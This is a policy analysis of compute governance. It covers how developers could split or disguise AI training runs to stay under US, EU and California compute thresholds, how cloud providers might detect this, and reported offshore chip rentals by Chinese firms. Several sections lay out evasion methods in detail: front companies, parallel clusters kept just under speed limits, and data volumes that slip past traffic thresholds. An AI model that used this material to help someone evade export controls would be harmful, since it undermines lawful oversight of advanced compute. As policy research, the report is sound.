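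Suppose a government required providers to report any single job of 10^25 FLOP or more. A customer with a run of 10^26 FLOP could divide it into 11 stages of about 9.1×10^24 FLOP. The customer could use 48,000 H100s throughout and still finish in about 60 days, plus the time to move the model between accounts. Seferis and Fist consider this the simplest and cheapest form of structuring, because the technical work hardly changes.

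Splitting a run into sequential stages doesn't keep a customer below a capacity threshold, because the customer would be using 48,000 H100s from the first day. To stay under 12,000,000 TPP at each site, the customer has to run smaller clusters at several sites at once, or use one small cluster for years.

The EU and California thresholds count all the computation that goes into a model, wherever it takes place, so a developer that splits a run must also conceal the total to escape them, which is evasion. Under the Remote Access Rule, however, the Shenzhen company could rent 700 H100s from each of several data centers in its own name, without lying to anyone. This may be legal avoidance if the sites are not "linked data centers", although the connection the company needs between them might make them linked.

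A company that uses a front to pass as Singaporean does not need to split its training run, because only capacity for covered customers counts toward the rule's threshold. Splitting is therefore most useful to a customer willing to give its real name.

### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, so the threshold of 12,000,000, divided by 16, is 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 7.5×10^17. By the National Law Review commentary's estimates, about 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s reach this speed. In this section, a "block" means this much capacity.

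Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so they run below their peak speed. Heim and Egan's estimate of 48,000 H100s for a 60-day run implies that the chips achieve about 40 percent of peak, a figure known as utilization. At 40 percent utilization, a block performs 3×10^17 operations a second, or about 9.5×10^24 a year, and needs about 13 months to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A covered customer willing to wait that long could therefore pass the threshold from a single site without splitting the run.

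A company competing at the frontier can't wait that long. Finishing a run of 5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take 193 blocks, or about 146,000 H100s, and cost roughly $1.75 billion at $5 per chip-hour. For comparison, Rahman reports that the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used 6.6×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5. A run of that size would take 26 blocks for 100 days.

These figures change with utilization and with the number format, meaning how many bits the chips use for each number.

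| Utilization and format | FLOP per block per year | Time for one block to reach 10^25 | Time for one block to reach 10^26 | Blocks for 5×10^26 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent, 16-bit | 7.1×10^24 | 17 months | 14 years | 258 |
| 40 percent, 16-bit | 9.5×10^24 | 13 months | 11 years | 193 |
| 50 percent, 16-bit | 1.2×10^25 | 10 months | 8 years | 155 |
| 40 percent, 8-bit | 1.9×10^25 | 6 months | 5 years | 97 |

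An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and its TPP is the same either way. A customer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore perform up to twice as many operations under the same threshold. The real gain is usually smaller, because some parts of training need more precise numbers.

Faster chips don't help in the same way, because TPP already measures speed. A block contains fewer of them but can do the same amount of work. The B300, Nvidia's successor to the B200, is worse for this purpose. It takes only 223 B300s to reach the threshold, but the chip's high TPP comes from its speed at four-bit operations, so a block of B300s performs about a third fewer 16-bit operations than a block of B200s.

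Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better training methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability to about a third each year. If that continues, a model that takes 5×10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7×10^26 in a year and 5.6×10^25 in two. The number of blocks needed to train it in 100 days would fall from 193 to 65 and then to 22. The best models will also have improved by then, so a fixed threshold may still keep a customer behind the frontier, even though it lets the customer train increasingly capable models.

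### How separate clusters train one model

In ordinary large-scale training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step they average their proposed changes to the weights, so that the copies stay identical. Each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 72 billion weights takes up 144 gigabytes. Uploading that over an internet connection at 110 megabits a second takes nearly three hours, while the training step may take less than a minute.

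Low-communication training lets the copies differ for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. All the clusters start from the same weights, and each then trains alone on its own data for a fixed number of local steps. Each cluster then works out how far its weights have moved, and the clusters average these changes:

average change = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

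Here M is the number of clusters, θ_start is the shared starting point, and θ_m is where cluster m ended up. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and after 100 local steps it is 0.90 in one cluster and 0.94 in another. The changes are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so with plain averaging both clusters begin the next round at 0.92. DiLoCo also applies momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' changes into the current one. This produces a much better model than plain averaging, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

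Exchanging updates every 100 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 100, and compression cuts it further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 and stored the rest to add to later updates. This made each update more than 146 times smaller. The participants also took 30 local steps between exchanges, so each sent about 4,400 times less data than if it had sent full updates after every step.

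The drawback of this saving is that copies that train alone drift apart. Rahman compares two copies to walkers descending parallel valleys, whose average position may be on the hill between them. Adding more copies tends to waste more of the computing power.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś and colleagues, 2025) reports that low-communication training works well even when participants drop out and return, and that the copies can train on quite different data. It also reports evidence that the method works better for larger models and can even outperform ordinary training in some settings.

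### Results so far

The early experiments cut communication by a factor of about 500 while training models with 100 million to 1 billion weights, according to Seferis and Fist. Those models are tiny by frontier standards. Much of the early evidence also concerned how well models predicted text. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) noted that researchers had paid less attention to performance on practical tasks, especially after fine-tuning.

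In 2024 the INTELLECT-1 project trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s at 14 nodes connected over the internet. The nodes computed for about 38 minutes between synchronizations, and each synchronization took 8.3 minutes on average. Lidin and colleagues calculate that the chips were computing about 82 percent of the time.

Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips. They alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, and none needed approval in advance.

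The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally in 2023 on nearly twice as much text. The two runs used different data and methods, so the comparison can't show how much distributed training reduced the model's quality. Completing a distributed run doesn't guarantee a good model. A checkpoint of Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model trained over the internet on a similar amount of text, scored 24.2 percent, about what guessing would achieve.

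In a more controlled comparison, Douillard and colleagues at Google trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, once normally and once split across eight groups of chips that worked independently. The ordinary model averaged 70.1 on text tests and 58.7 on image tests, and the split one averaged 69.8 and 58.8. The split version also did about as well at 9 billion weights, the largest size they compared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a training run for a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, on links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

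In Google's version, Decoupled DiLoCo, the groups do not wait for each other. A central program combines updates from whichever groups are ready, and a group that stalls can rejoin later. In a simulation of hardware failures among 1.2 million chips, this kept 88 percent of the computing time productive, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that could drop failed machines. The researchers used only on the order of a thousand chips, so the result is evidence about how the method handles failures but does not prove that it works with a million chips.

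The table compares the public runs with the legal thresholds. The figures for INTELLECT-1 and the Google model use the common rule of thumb that training FLOP is six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. The other figures, except those for the hypothetical run, come from Rahman.

| Run or threshold | Training FLOP | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 5-billion-weight model | 3×10^22 | 0.06 |
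| INTELLECT-1 | 6×10^22 | 0.13 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8×10^23 | 1 |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 21 |
| GPT-5 (Epoch AI estimate) | 6.6×10^25 | 138 |
| California threshold | 10^26 | 208 |
| Hypothetical frontier run | 5×10^26 | 1,042 |

Covenant-72B is the largest published run of this kind, but it would not have needed to be split to stay under the US threshold. If each of the 20 participants had eight B200s, their combined TPP was about 5.8 million, less than half that of a block. A full block at 40 percent utilization could do the same amount of computation in under three weeks.

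### Could splitting work at frontier scale?

Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), modeled training runs much larger than these experiments. He assumed that no site had more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, the limit in a proposed international agreement, and that the sites had ordinary 100-megabit internet connections. He estimated that $31 million worth of hardware could reach 10^25 FLOP within about two years, and that $3.8 billion worth could reach 10^26. The cost rises more than a hundredfold for a tenfold increase in computing because larger networks are much less efficient.

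In his model, long gaps between exchanges reduce useful computing by 2 to 10 percent, and compression reduces it by about 1 percent. Drift between copies has a much larger effect, leaving between 15 and 90 percent of the computing useful in most of the runs he modeled. At 10^26 FLOP, the combined losses mean that the network has to perform about 2.5 times as many operations as a single cluster would. Small sites also lack the memory for a very large model, so they train a smaller one for too long. The result is only as good as a well-proportioned model trained with 2.1×10^25 FLOP.

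Splitting a run is much easier under the Remote Access Rule's threshold than in Rahman's scenario. A block has about 47 times the capacity of one of his sites, so it can hold a much larger model, and the customer needs far fewer copies. His cost estimates are therefore too high for a customer trying to stay below the US threshold.

All such estimates rely heavily on extrapolation. Rahman fitted his main efficiency figures to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, then applied them to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more copies. He thinks his conclusion that split runs can cross the thresholds is robust, but he considers the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. He also assumes that the developer has enough good data and that every site reports on time.

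The number of blocks a customer needs depends heavily on how long it can wait. In the model Rahman uses, a run is too long if a competitor could start later, with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish ahead. At current rates of progress, the limit is about four and a half months, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 29 blocks, before counting any efficiency loss. If a strict international agreement slowed progress enough to make a two-year run worthwhile, six blocks would be enough.

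Each block of the split run needs a host with several hundred advanced chips to spare, and other covered customers may already be using part of that host's allowance. More contracts also create more chances of exposure. If each contract had an independent 1 percent chance of revealing the whole operation, an illustrative figure, the combined risk would be about 6 percent for six contracts, 25 percent for 29 and 86 percent for 193. A modest split would therefore be much safer than a very large one. Using a separate front company for each of 193 contracts, at $0.5 million each, would add about $97 million, or less than 6 percent of the rental bill. Finding enough hosts and people who can keep a secret would probably be harder than finding the money.

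Rahman expects a split operation to need many more people than a single cluster, because someone has to buy, install and maintain equipment at every site. Any of them could report it. A customer that rents compute leaves most of the maintenance to its hosts, but still needs engineers who can keep clusters with different hardware and software working on one model. The hosts' staff may also notice something suspicious.

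Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, 146,000 H100s would suffer about 70 a day. In ordinary training, one failure can stop every chip, but Decoupled DiLoCo confines the interruption to one cluster. The run can therefore also continue after a host closes an account, which makes it harder to stop.

These constraints make a split across a handful of sites much more plausible than one across 193. Covenant-72B had up to 20 participants, so six or even 29 blocks would not require many more copies than that. The model would still be far larger than any that researchers have publicly trained this way, and the customer might discover a problem only after paying months of rental fees. A firm that can rent one large cluster through a front company may well prefer to do that.

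A developer that splits a training run also has to keep the split secret. Seferis and Fist think cloud providers could detect most splitting from records they already keep. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a large operation would be very unlikely to stay hidden under the international agreement MIRI proposes.

### What thresholds on pre-training miss

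The calculations so far concern pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then improve the model in ways that can add a lot of capability with much less computing power. California's threshold counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer, but a rule that covers only large pre-training runs would not count them.

**Fine-tuning** continues training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, gets the benefit of the pre-training without renting chips for it. The agreement that Rahman examines would set a lower threshold for fine-tuning, 10^23 FLOP, but one block could do that much computation in about four days. Seferis and Fist point out that fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety training cheaply. They considered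 this mostly a concern for future models, because starting from an existing model saves very little if dangerous capabilities appear only after a hundredfold increase in computing power. Their argument becomes weaker as open models improve.

**Reinforcement learning** has the model attempt many tasks and adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that score well. It can be easier to split than pre-training because separate machines can generate attempts and send back only the results, though they need an updated copy of the model from time to time. Developers can use a great deal of computing power on this phase, so a threshold that ignores it may leave out a growing share of the training.

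**Distillation** trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Suppose the Shenzhen company collects 10 billion tokens of answers and uses them to train an open model with 70 billion weights. By the six-times rule, this takes 4.2×10^21 FLOP, which one block can perform in about four hours. Training the stronger model may have taken 10,000 times as much computing power, but another developer did that training. The company's model will usually remain weaker overall than the stronger one, though it may come close on the tasks the answers cover.

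The Remote Access Rule's capacity threshold applies regardless of use, so it covers fine-tuning on 3,000 H100s just as it covers pre-training. But fine-tuning and distillation often need far fewer chips, and a customer that needs only 100 H100s has no reason to split its work.

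## Detecting training that has been split or disguised

When a customer splits a training run, every host it uses has records of how many chips the customer rented, for how long, and how much data went in and out. Seferis and Fist argue that cloud providers could use such records to detect most splitting. They ran no experiments, so the strength of their theoretical argument depends on their assumptions.

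### Five assumptions

- **Few providers.** Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- **Recorded workloads.** Providers record the hardware each job uses, how long it runs, how much energy it takes, and how much data moves between machines and to the outside. They can do this without reading the customer's code or data.
- **Working KYC checks.** Providers know which customer runs which job.
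- **Shared reporting.** Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, perhaps using codes in place of customers' names.
- **A deadline.** The developer wants its model within about 18 months. If detection forces a run to take three years or more, Seferis and Fist count that as success, because the frontier will have moved on.

### How the method works

The provider first sorts jobs using three thresholds: C for total operations, R for operations per second, and B for the rate at which machines exchange data. It classifies a job as training if the job reaches all three thresholds or the customer declares it as training. A job that reaches only one or two is classified as "potentially training". If the legal threshold is 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24 for this step, so that the provider can still detect the parts of a split run.

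They would set R so low that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. For a model that takes 10^26 operations to train and a minimum of three years, R is about 1.06×10^18 operations a second, the peak 16-bit speed of roughly 1,070 H100s.

The provider then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. For jobs that run one after another, with combined operations C_s and combined running time t, the test is:

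inspect if C_s ≥ C, or if C_s / t ≥ R

Here C is the legal threshold itself. For jobs that run at the same time, the provider adds up only those that exchange more than a set amount of data, D, and applies the same test to the total. A last check covers mixtures of the two.

The speed test makes this method strong against sequential splitting. In the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run on 48,000 H100s, each of the 11 stages runs at about 1.9×10^19 operations a second, or 18 times R, so each triggers an inspection. Using a separate account for each stage doesn't help the customer, because the provider doesn't need to link the accounts.

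Parallel splitting is harder to catch because it divides the speed of training as well as the total computation. Each cluster may stay below R, so the provider has to work out which clusters are part of the same training run.

The method also produces false alarms. A laboratory that trains ten unrelated models, each using 10^25 operations, reaches the same total as one that splits a single run of 10^26, and the sequential test does not check whether one job continues another. A large cluster used only to answer users' requests can also exceed R. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they expect few customers to operate at that scale.

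### How much traffic a split run leaves

Seferis and Fist write that their method can fail when clusters train almost independently and exchange very little data. For example, a developer might train parts of a model, known as experts, separately and combine them at the end. Detection would be even harder if a run could be divided into a hundred small jobs instead of ten large ones.

They thought this unlikely at the frontier. They argued that even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave a great deal of data to send, and that the exchanges would come at regular intervals. An ordinary training run should exchange nothing with the outside, so any such traffic would be suspicious. But they relied on early experiments with small models. Participants in the much larger Covenant-72B run have since exchanged about 4,400 times less data than ordinary training requires.

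Seferis and Fist would set the threshold D by multiplying the size of the model by the expected number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. Suppose a model of Covenant's size, 144 gigabytes, needs 100,000 updates, so that sending every update in full would take 14.4 million gigabytes. Dividing by 1,000 gives a D of 14,400 gigabytes, but a cluster using Covenant's methods would send only about 3,300 and escape detection. Dividing by 10,000 gives a D of 1,440 gigabytes, which would catch the cluster, but a customer that saved ten copies of a model that size to outside storage would also reach it.

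Regular timing is also a weaker clue than it seemed, because developers could probably mask their communication patterns, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*.

Internet companies are even less well placed to notice. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could enlist them to look for suspicious transfers, but warns that competent adversaries might defeat this. Most traffic is encrypted, so a monitor could see only its volume and route. Rahman calculates that small sites could together train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP with less traffic than an average American home connection can carry. He thinks traffic monitoring is likely to be ineffective, but calls for more research.

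### The assumptions in 2026

The assumption that there are few providers is probably the most outdated. In 2024 *Governing Through the Cloud* also predicted that there would be few capable companies, and named nine notable operators of very large data centers. Megaspeed, which grew quickly from 2024, was not among them. There seems to be no reliable public count of providers with large clusters in 2026.

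The precise number affects how many companies have to report, though Seferis and Fist say it isn't important and it doesn't affect their calculations. When a run is split, the relevant hosts include companies that can supply only one part of it, and many more companies can spare 1,000 H100s than 48,000.

Recorded workloads are the most secure of the five. Customers can hardly falsify the billing data on what hardware they used and for how long, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*. This data alone sets an upper limit on how much computation a customer can have used for training. For example, 3,000 H100s running for 60 days can perform at most 1.5×10^25 16-bit operations. Customers can alter finer measurements, such as the traffic between machines, but doing so probably reduces performance.

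Shared reporting has weakened since Seferis and Fist wrote. They cited the US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but the White House rescinded it in January 2025. According to the National Law Review, the Remote Access Rule requires exporters to keep records of data centers' customer checks. Those records don't cover the jobs that customers run. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports, which would reveal capacity but not who was training what.

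A reporting system could still work if a few hosts stayed outside it. If a customer split a training run equally among six hosts and two reported nothing, reports from the other four would still cover two thirds of the run. But if only one host reported, its records would show what looked like an ordinary medium-sized customer.

The milder objection is that some hosts will always be missing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Mueller goes further and maintains that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure. His claim seems too strong for runs that need tens of thousands of advanced chips, since few organizations have that many, but it becomes more persuasive as the parts of a split run get smaller.

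The 18-month deadline is generous for a company competing at the frontier. Rahman's limit of about four and a half months for a sensible run comes from the formula

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, currently about 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25. Even his two-year limit under a strict international agreement is within the three years that Seferis and Fist would use to set R.

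A customer that doesn't need the best model can wait longer for its training to finish. The R calculated above would allow a run of 10^25 operations in about 110 days. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a regulator would have to lower R at the same rate to keep controlling that capability. The limit would fall from 1,070 H100s to about 360 after one year and 120 after two. Seferis and Fist say that only the thresholds would need adjusting, but each adjustment would put many more ordinary customers over them.

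### Recognizing training from a chip's readings

The method also fails if a customer can make training look like something else. Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but cannot remove the computation that training needs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested how well a monitor could tell deliberately disguised training from other work.

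The study used telemetry, meaning routine readings of how a chip is running. It recorded nine measurements every second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was. None of these exposes the customer's code, data or model, and collecting them does not noticeably slow the chip. The study also checked the power readings against an external meter for 49 workloads on a desktop computer.

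The study covered 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference (using a finished model to produce output such as answers or images), and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation or cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half the training runs were disguised. Rahman and Tajdari trained a program, called a classifier, to decide whether each half-minute of readings came from training.

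Across the whole collection, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It missed about 1 percent of the training samples and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the others. For undisguised work, it was also at least 99 percent accurate on chip models whose readings it had not been trained on.

The harder test had five rounds. In each, the researchers devised new disguises and then retrained the classifier. The table gives the range of detection rates, first for the classifier as it was before the round, then for a version retrained on other disguises but not the one being tested.

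| Round | Earlier classifier | Retrained classifier, unfamiliar disguise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5, evader knows how the classifier works | 6–100% | 43–87% |

After training on examples of a particular disguise, the classifier detected it every time. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage, especially when training uses several chips. This is encouraging because frontier models are trained on many chips.

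The middle column is the better guide to how well detection works against a new disguise. A provider needs examples of a disguise to retrain its classifier, and a customer whose disguise works won't supply them. In the third round, the earlier classifier caught only about half of the disguised training. Monitoring for longer may not help much either, because a disguise that escapes detection for a minute may keep working for a month.

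Energy use is the most durable clue to disguised training. During training, a model processes some text and then works backward through the computation to calculate how to change its weights. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. Inference needs only the forward step, so training takes about three times as much computation and energy for the same amount of text. A customer can spread this energy use over more time or more chips, or reduce it by training less, but can't otherwise avoid it.

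This makes disguising training expensive. If only a quarter of a cluster's work goes into training, the customer needs four times as many chip-hours, and a $50 million run costs $200 million. The customer might recover some of the money by selling the cluster's other work. The constraint also applies to the energy used per word, which a power meter alone can't measure. A busy inference cluster can draw a lot of power too, so the classifier has to combine power with other readings.

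The experiments used at most eight chips in one machine and about 117 chip-hours in all. A cluster of 3,000 H100s would use that many chip-hours in less than three minutes. The results are good evidence that training leaves a recognizable trace, but weak evidence about error rates in a large commercial data center running thousands of different jobs. *Governing Through the Cloud* warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if providers had to report every suspected violation to a regulator.

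The results also depend on genuine readings. A provider that controls its machines can collect readings from a customer who rents part of the system, but in a bare-metal rental the customer controls much more of the software. A data center operator helping to hide the training could forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring such an operator would require chips with tamper-resistant readings, a secure channel to the regulator, and protection for the monitoring software.

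Even a perfect classifier would have limited use under the Remote Access Rule, because the rule counts capacity regardless of how the customer uses it. A classifier would most obviously apply to the exception for recommender systems, but companies train those systems too, so detecting training would not show that the customer had switched to a language model.

### The circular reliance on identity

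After recognizing training, the provider must also find the other parts of the run. In Seferis and Fist's second step, the provider starts with a customer's identity and adds up that customer's jobs. If the customer has already defeated the KYC check, the provider starts from the wrong identity and gets the wrong total.

Suppose the Shenzhen company uses six Singaporean front companies, and each rents 1,000 H100s from a different data center. Each cluster has a peak speed of about 9.9×10^17 operations a second, just under R. The six clusters have a combined peak speed of more than five times R, and in 100 days at 40 percent utilization they could perform about 2×10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold. Each job passes 10^24 operations within a few weeks, so every host would mark its job "potentially training". But the records list six customers with one job each, and the method never adds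 the jobs together.

Replacing names with codes doesn't help, because six companies would get six codes. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, customers can falsify much of the information about who they are, but records of their hardware use are very hard to alter. The method uses the identity information to decide which hardware records to combine.

Detection does not rely entirely on identity. The speed test catches a fast sequential run whoever the customer is. A regulator could also drop the first filter and compare all suspicious jobs, regardless of customer name. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a reason to do so, warning that judging each data center separately is imprecise because developers can pool chips across distant sites. The regulator would then need another way to link the jobs.

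### Linking jobs without a name

Direct traffic between two clusters would be the best evidence that a training run has been split between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests comparing how much data each cluster sends and which network addresses it communicates with. If two supposedly unrelated companies exchange large amounts of data throughout a training run, an investigator has good reason to ask why. The link is harder to detect if the data passes through a third party.

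If the regulator can't see traffic, it would have to look for technical similarities between jobs. Two jobs might use the same amount of memory, pause at the same times, or start and stop together. Or one might end shortly before another begins with a model of the same size. These signs suggest a link, but many unrelated customers use the same chips, software and open models, so their jobs will look alike too.

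The number of comparisons makes this worse. Suppose providers report 1,000 large jobs, and six of them belong to one split run. Only 15 of the 499,500 possible pairs are real links. A test that wrongly matches just 0.1 percent of unrelated pairs would produce about 500 false links. These figures are illustrative, but technical similarity is probably more useful for choosing which customers to investigate than for proving that two customers are the same. A group of six jobs that all match each other would stand out more than a single matching pair.

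No public study seems to have tested this kind of matching on real training jobs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier can detect training on a chip, but they did not test whether it could detect that two clusters were training the same model.

### Why providers can't easily combine their records

If one provider hosted all six clusters in its data centers, it could compare them fairly easily. It would have traffic records for both ends of each connection, as well as records of the payments, devices and contracts, and it would measure all the clusters in the same way. If the clusters were spread across six providers, each provider would see only one customer and one end of the traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing earlier work, calls detection without information sharing between providers "challenging".

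Providers already share some customer records, for example to prevent fraud and assess credit. But sharing details of large training runs raises two legal problems, which *Governing Through the Cloud* mentions but doesn't analyze.

Antitrust law is one obstacle to sharing customer information between cloud providers, which compete for the same customers. A provider that learns that a company rents 20,000 chips from a rival, on a contract ending in June, can time an offer or adjust its prices. Regular exchanges of such information could also make it easier for providers to avoid competing with each other.

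The other is confidentiality. A company's chip use can reveal when it is training a new model and roughly how large the model is. Contracts may forbid a provider from disclosing this, and privacy law may apply to records about individual users. Removing names does little to protect the largest customers, since competitors could recognize them by the size of their clusters.

Some technical methods reduce how much providers have to share. *FedMon* (2025) describes a system in which separate computing clusters jointly train a model to detect unusual activity. Each cluster analyzes its own records and shares only model updates, not raw data. Detection improved across the clusters, but the system looks for anomalies within each cluster and was not designed to find AI training. Establishing that two particular jobs belong to the same training run is harder than jointly learning to recognize suspicious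 activity.

Providers could compare coded customer names while revealing very little, but the comparison would work only for customers who use the same name everywhere. To find a customer behind several fronts, providers would have to compare the timing, size and traffic of individual jobs, which are among the details they and their customers most want to keep private. Some proposals envisage a common body, which could compare jobs without showing one provider's records to another, but it would need the authority to collect those records.

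## Data centers in third countries

A common body could compare records only from providers that some government can order to hand them over. A compute provider has to obey the law of the country where it operates. US law applies to foreign providers mainly through their chips, because US export regulations cover American chips even after they leave the country, as well as many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A Malaysian data center with Nvidia chips is therefore subject to Malaysian law on most matters and to BIS's rules on who may use the chips.

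### How the host's country and chips matter

If a host rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese company that BIS has not licensed, BIS's options depend on where the host is and whose chips it has.

If a host in a cooperative country such as Japan has Nvidia chips, BIS can cut off its supply of chips, and the local police can obtain bank records and question the directors. But even in friendly countries, cooperation is limited because the police enforce local law. Singapore, for instance, investigated Megaspeed over declarations made in Singapore, not over breaches of US rules.

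If the host has the same chips but local enforcement is weak, it has only BIS to worry about. BIS can block its next shipment or add it to the Entity List, and the Commerce Department can threaten the country with import restrictions. None of these steps switches off chips that are already running. The threat of these steps works well on a host that plans to double in size every year, since its growth depends on Nvidia, but less well on one that is content to rent out the same 5,000 chips until they wear out.

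If a host uses only Chinese chips, BIS has no shipment to block. US law may still apply, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could breach the export regulations. But BIS would struggle to enforce this against a company that buys nothing American. Such a host has little to offer a Chinese customer, which can rent the same chips at home. It is more useful to a customer in Russia or Iran, or to anyone who wants to avoid American checks.

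### Offshore rentals on record

Journalists revealed most of the known cases of Chinese companies renting compute abroad. The table lists the cases reported in the most detail. Its last column compares each one with the Remote Access Rule's threshold, which did not exist when the companies made these deals.

| Customer and location | Chips | Money | Date | Multiple of the 2026 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
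| ByteDance, from Oracle in the United States | Unknown | Unknown | Reported June 2024 | Outside the rule |
| Unnamed Chinese company, Malaysia | About 300 servers | Unknown | March 2025 | About 3, if each had eight H100s |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | About $100 million for the servers | Reported November 2025 | About 7 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | $1.2 billion | December 2025 | About 45 |
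| Tencent, from Oracle in Southeast Asia | About 100,000 | About $7 billion over five years | Agreed in 2026, canceled by early November | About 130, if they were H100s |

The Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought the servers used by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that trains AI systems for finance and science. Tan doubts that individual rentals like this matter much, because INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but "orders of magnitude fewer" than a company needs to train a new one. That seems too dismissive. If the chips perform like B200s, they could do about 1.8×10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilization, roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. INF Tech would have needed 28 times as many chips to do 5×10^26 FLOP in that time, but it had enough to train a substantial model of its own.

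In the Malaysian case, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, according to The Wall Street Journal. The drives held data for training a model on rented servers, and the engineers planned to take the finished model home. Monitoring internet traffic would not have revealed the transfer. The trip also shows that a customer can easily change locations, since a team can carry its data to another country in a day.

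Tencent's agreement with Oracle was its largest overseas lease. It covered several data centers and required about 30 percent of the payment upfront, according to Reuters' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report that Reuters could not verify. On those terms, Tencent would have paid about $2.1 billion upfront.

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, Tan writes, but there is no public total for the chips they used. Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through a Singaporean company that it ultimately owns, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which cites documents that Bloomberg reviewed. The Next Web adds that Chinese customers often distance themselves from these arrangements even though the rules allowed them. An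 indirect contract from this period is therefore weak evidence of evasion, as the company might only have wanted to avoid publicity.

ByteDance rents from DayOne and Bridge, two of the region's biggest data center borrowers, according to The Business Times' *'Data centre financing may hit the brakes'*. Oracle is also a major supplier to ByteDance there. One site can involve several companies. Verdict's *Oracle to establish cloud services centre in Indonesia* (2025) reports that Oracle planned to lease all of DayOne's plots at a business park on the Indonesian island of Batam, with at least 120 megawatts of power. At the time, ByteDance was DayOne's largest client and Oracle its second largest. At such a site, DayOne may know how much electricity Oracle's servers draw without knowing whose models they train.

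The evidence on Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, is thinner. The Next Web reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia hardware and of accessing more chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. NDTV Profit relays reports that Moonshot also sought access through data centers in Europe, but it doesn't name a host or give a number of chips, and the reports aren't evidence that Moonshot completed a rental there.

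Little is known about rentals inside the United States. The Information reported in June 2024 that ByteDance was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle there. Tan thinks other Chinese companies probably do the same, but says the evidence is much more limited than for Southeast Asia.

### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. For clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, it puts the share at a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls the figures illustrative. In April, using an earlier model, it estimated that remote access supplied more than a third of all Chinese computing power, so the estimates depend heavily on the method.

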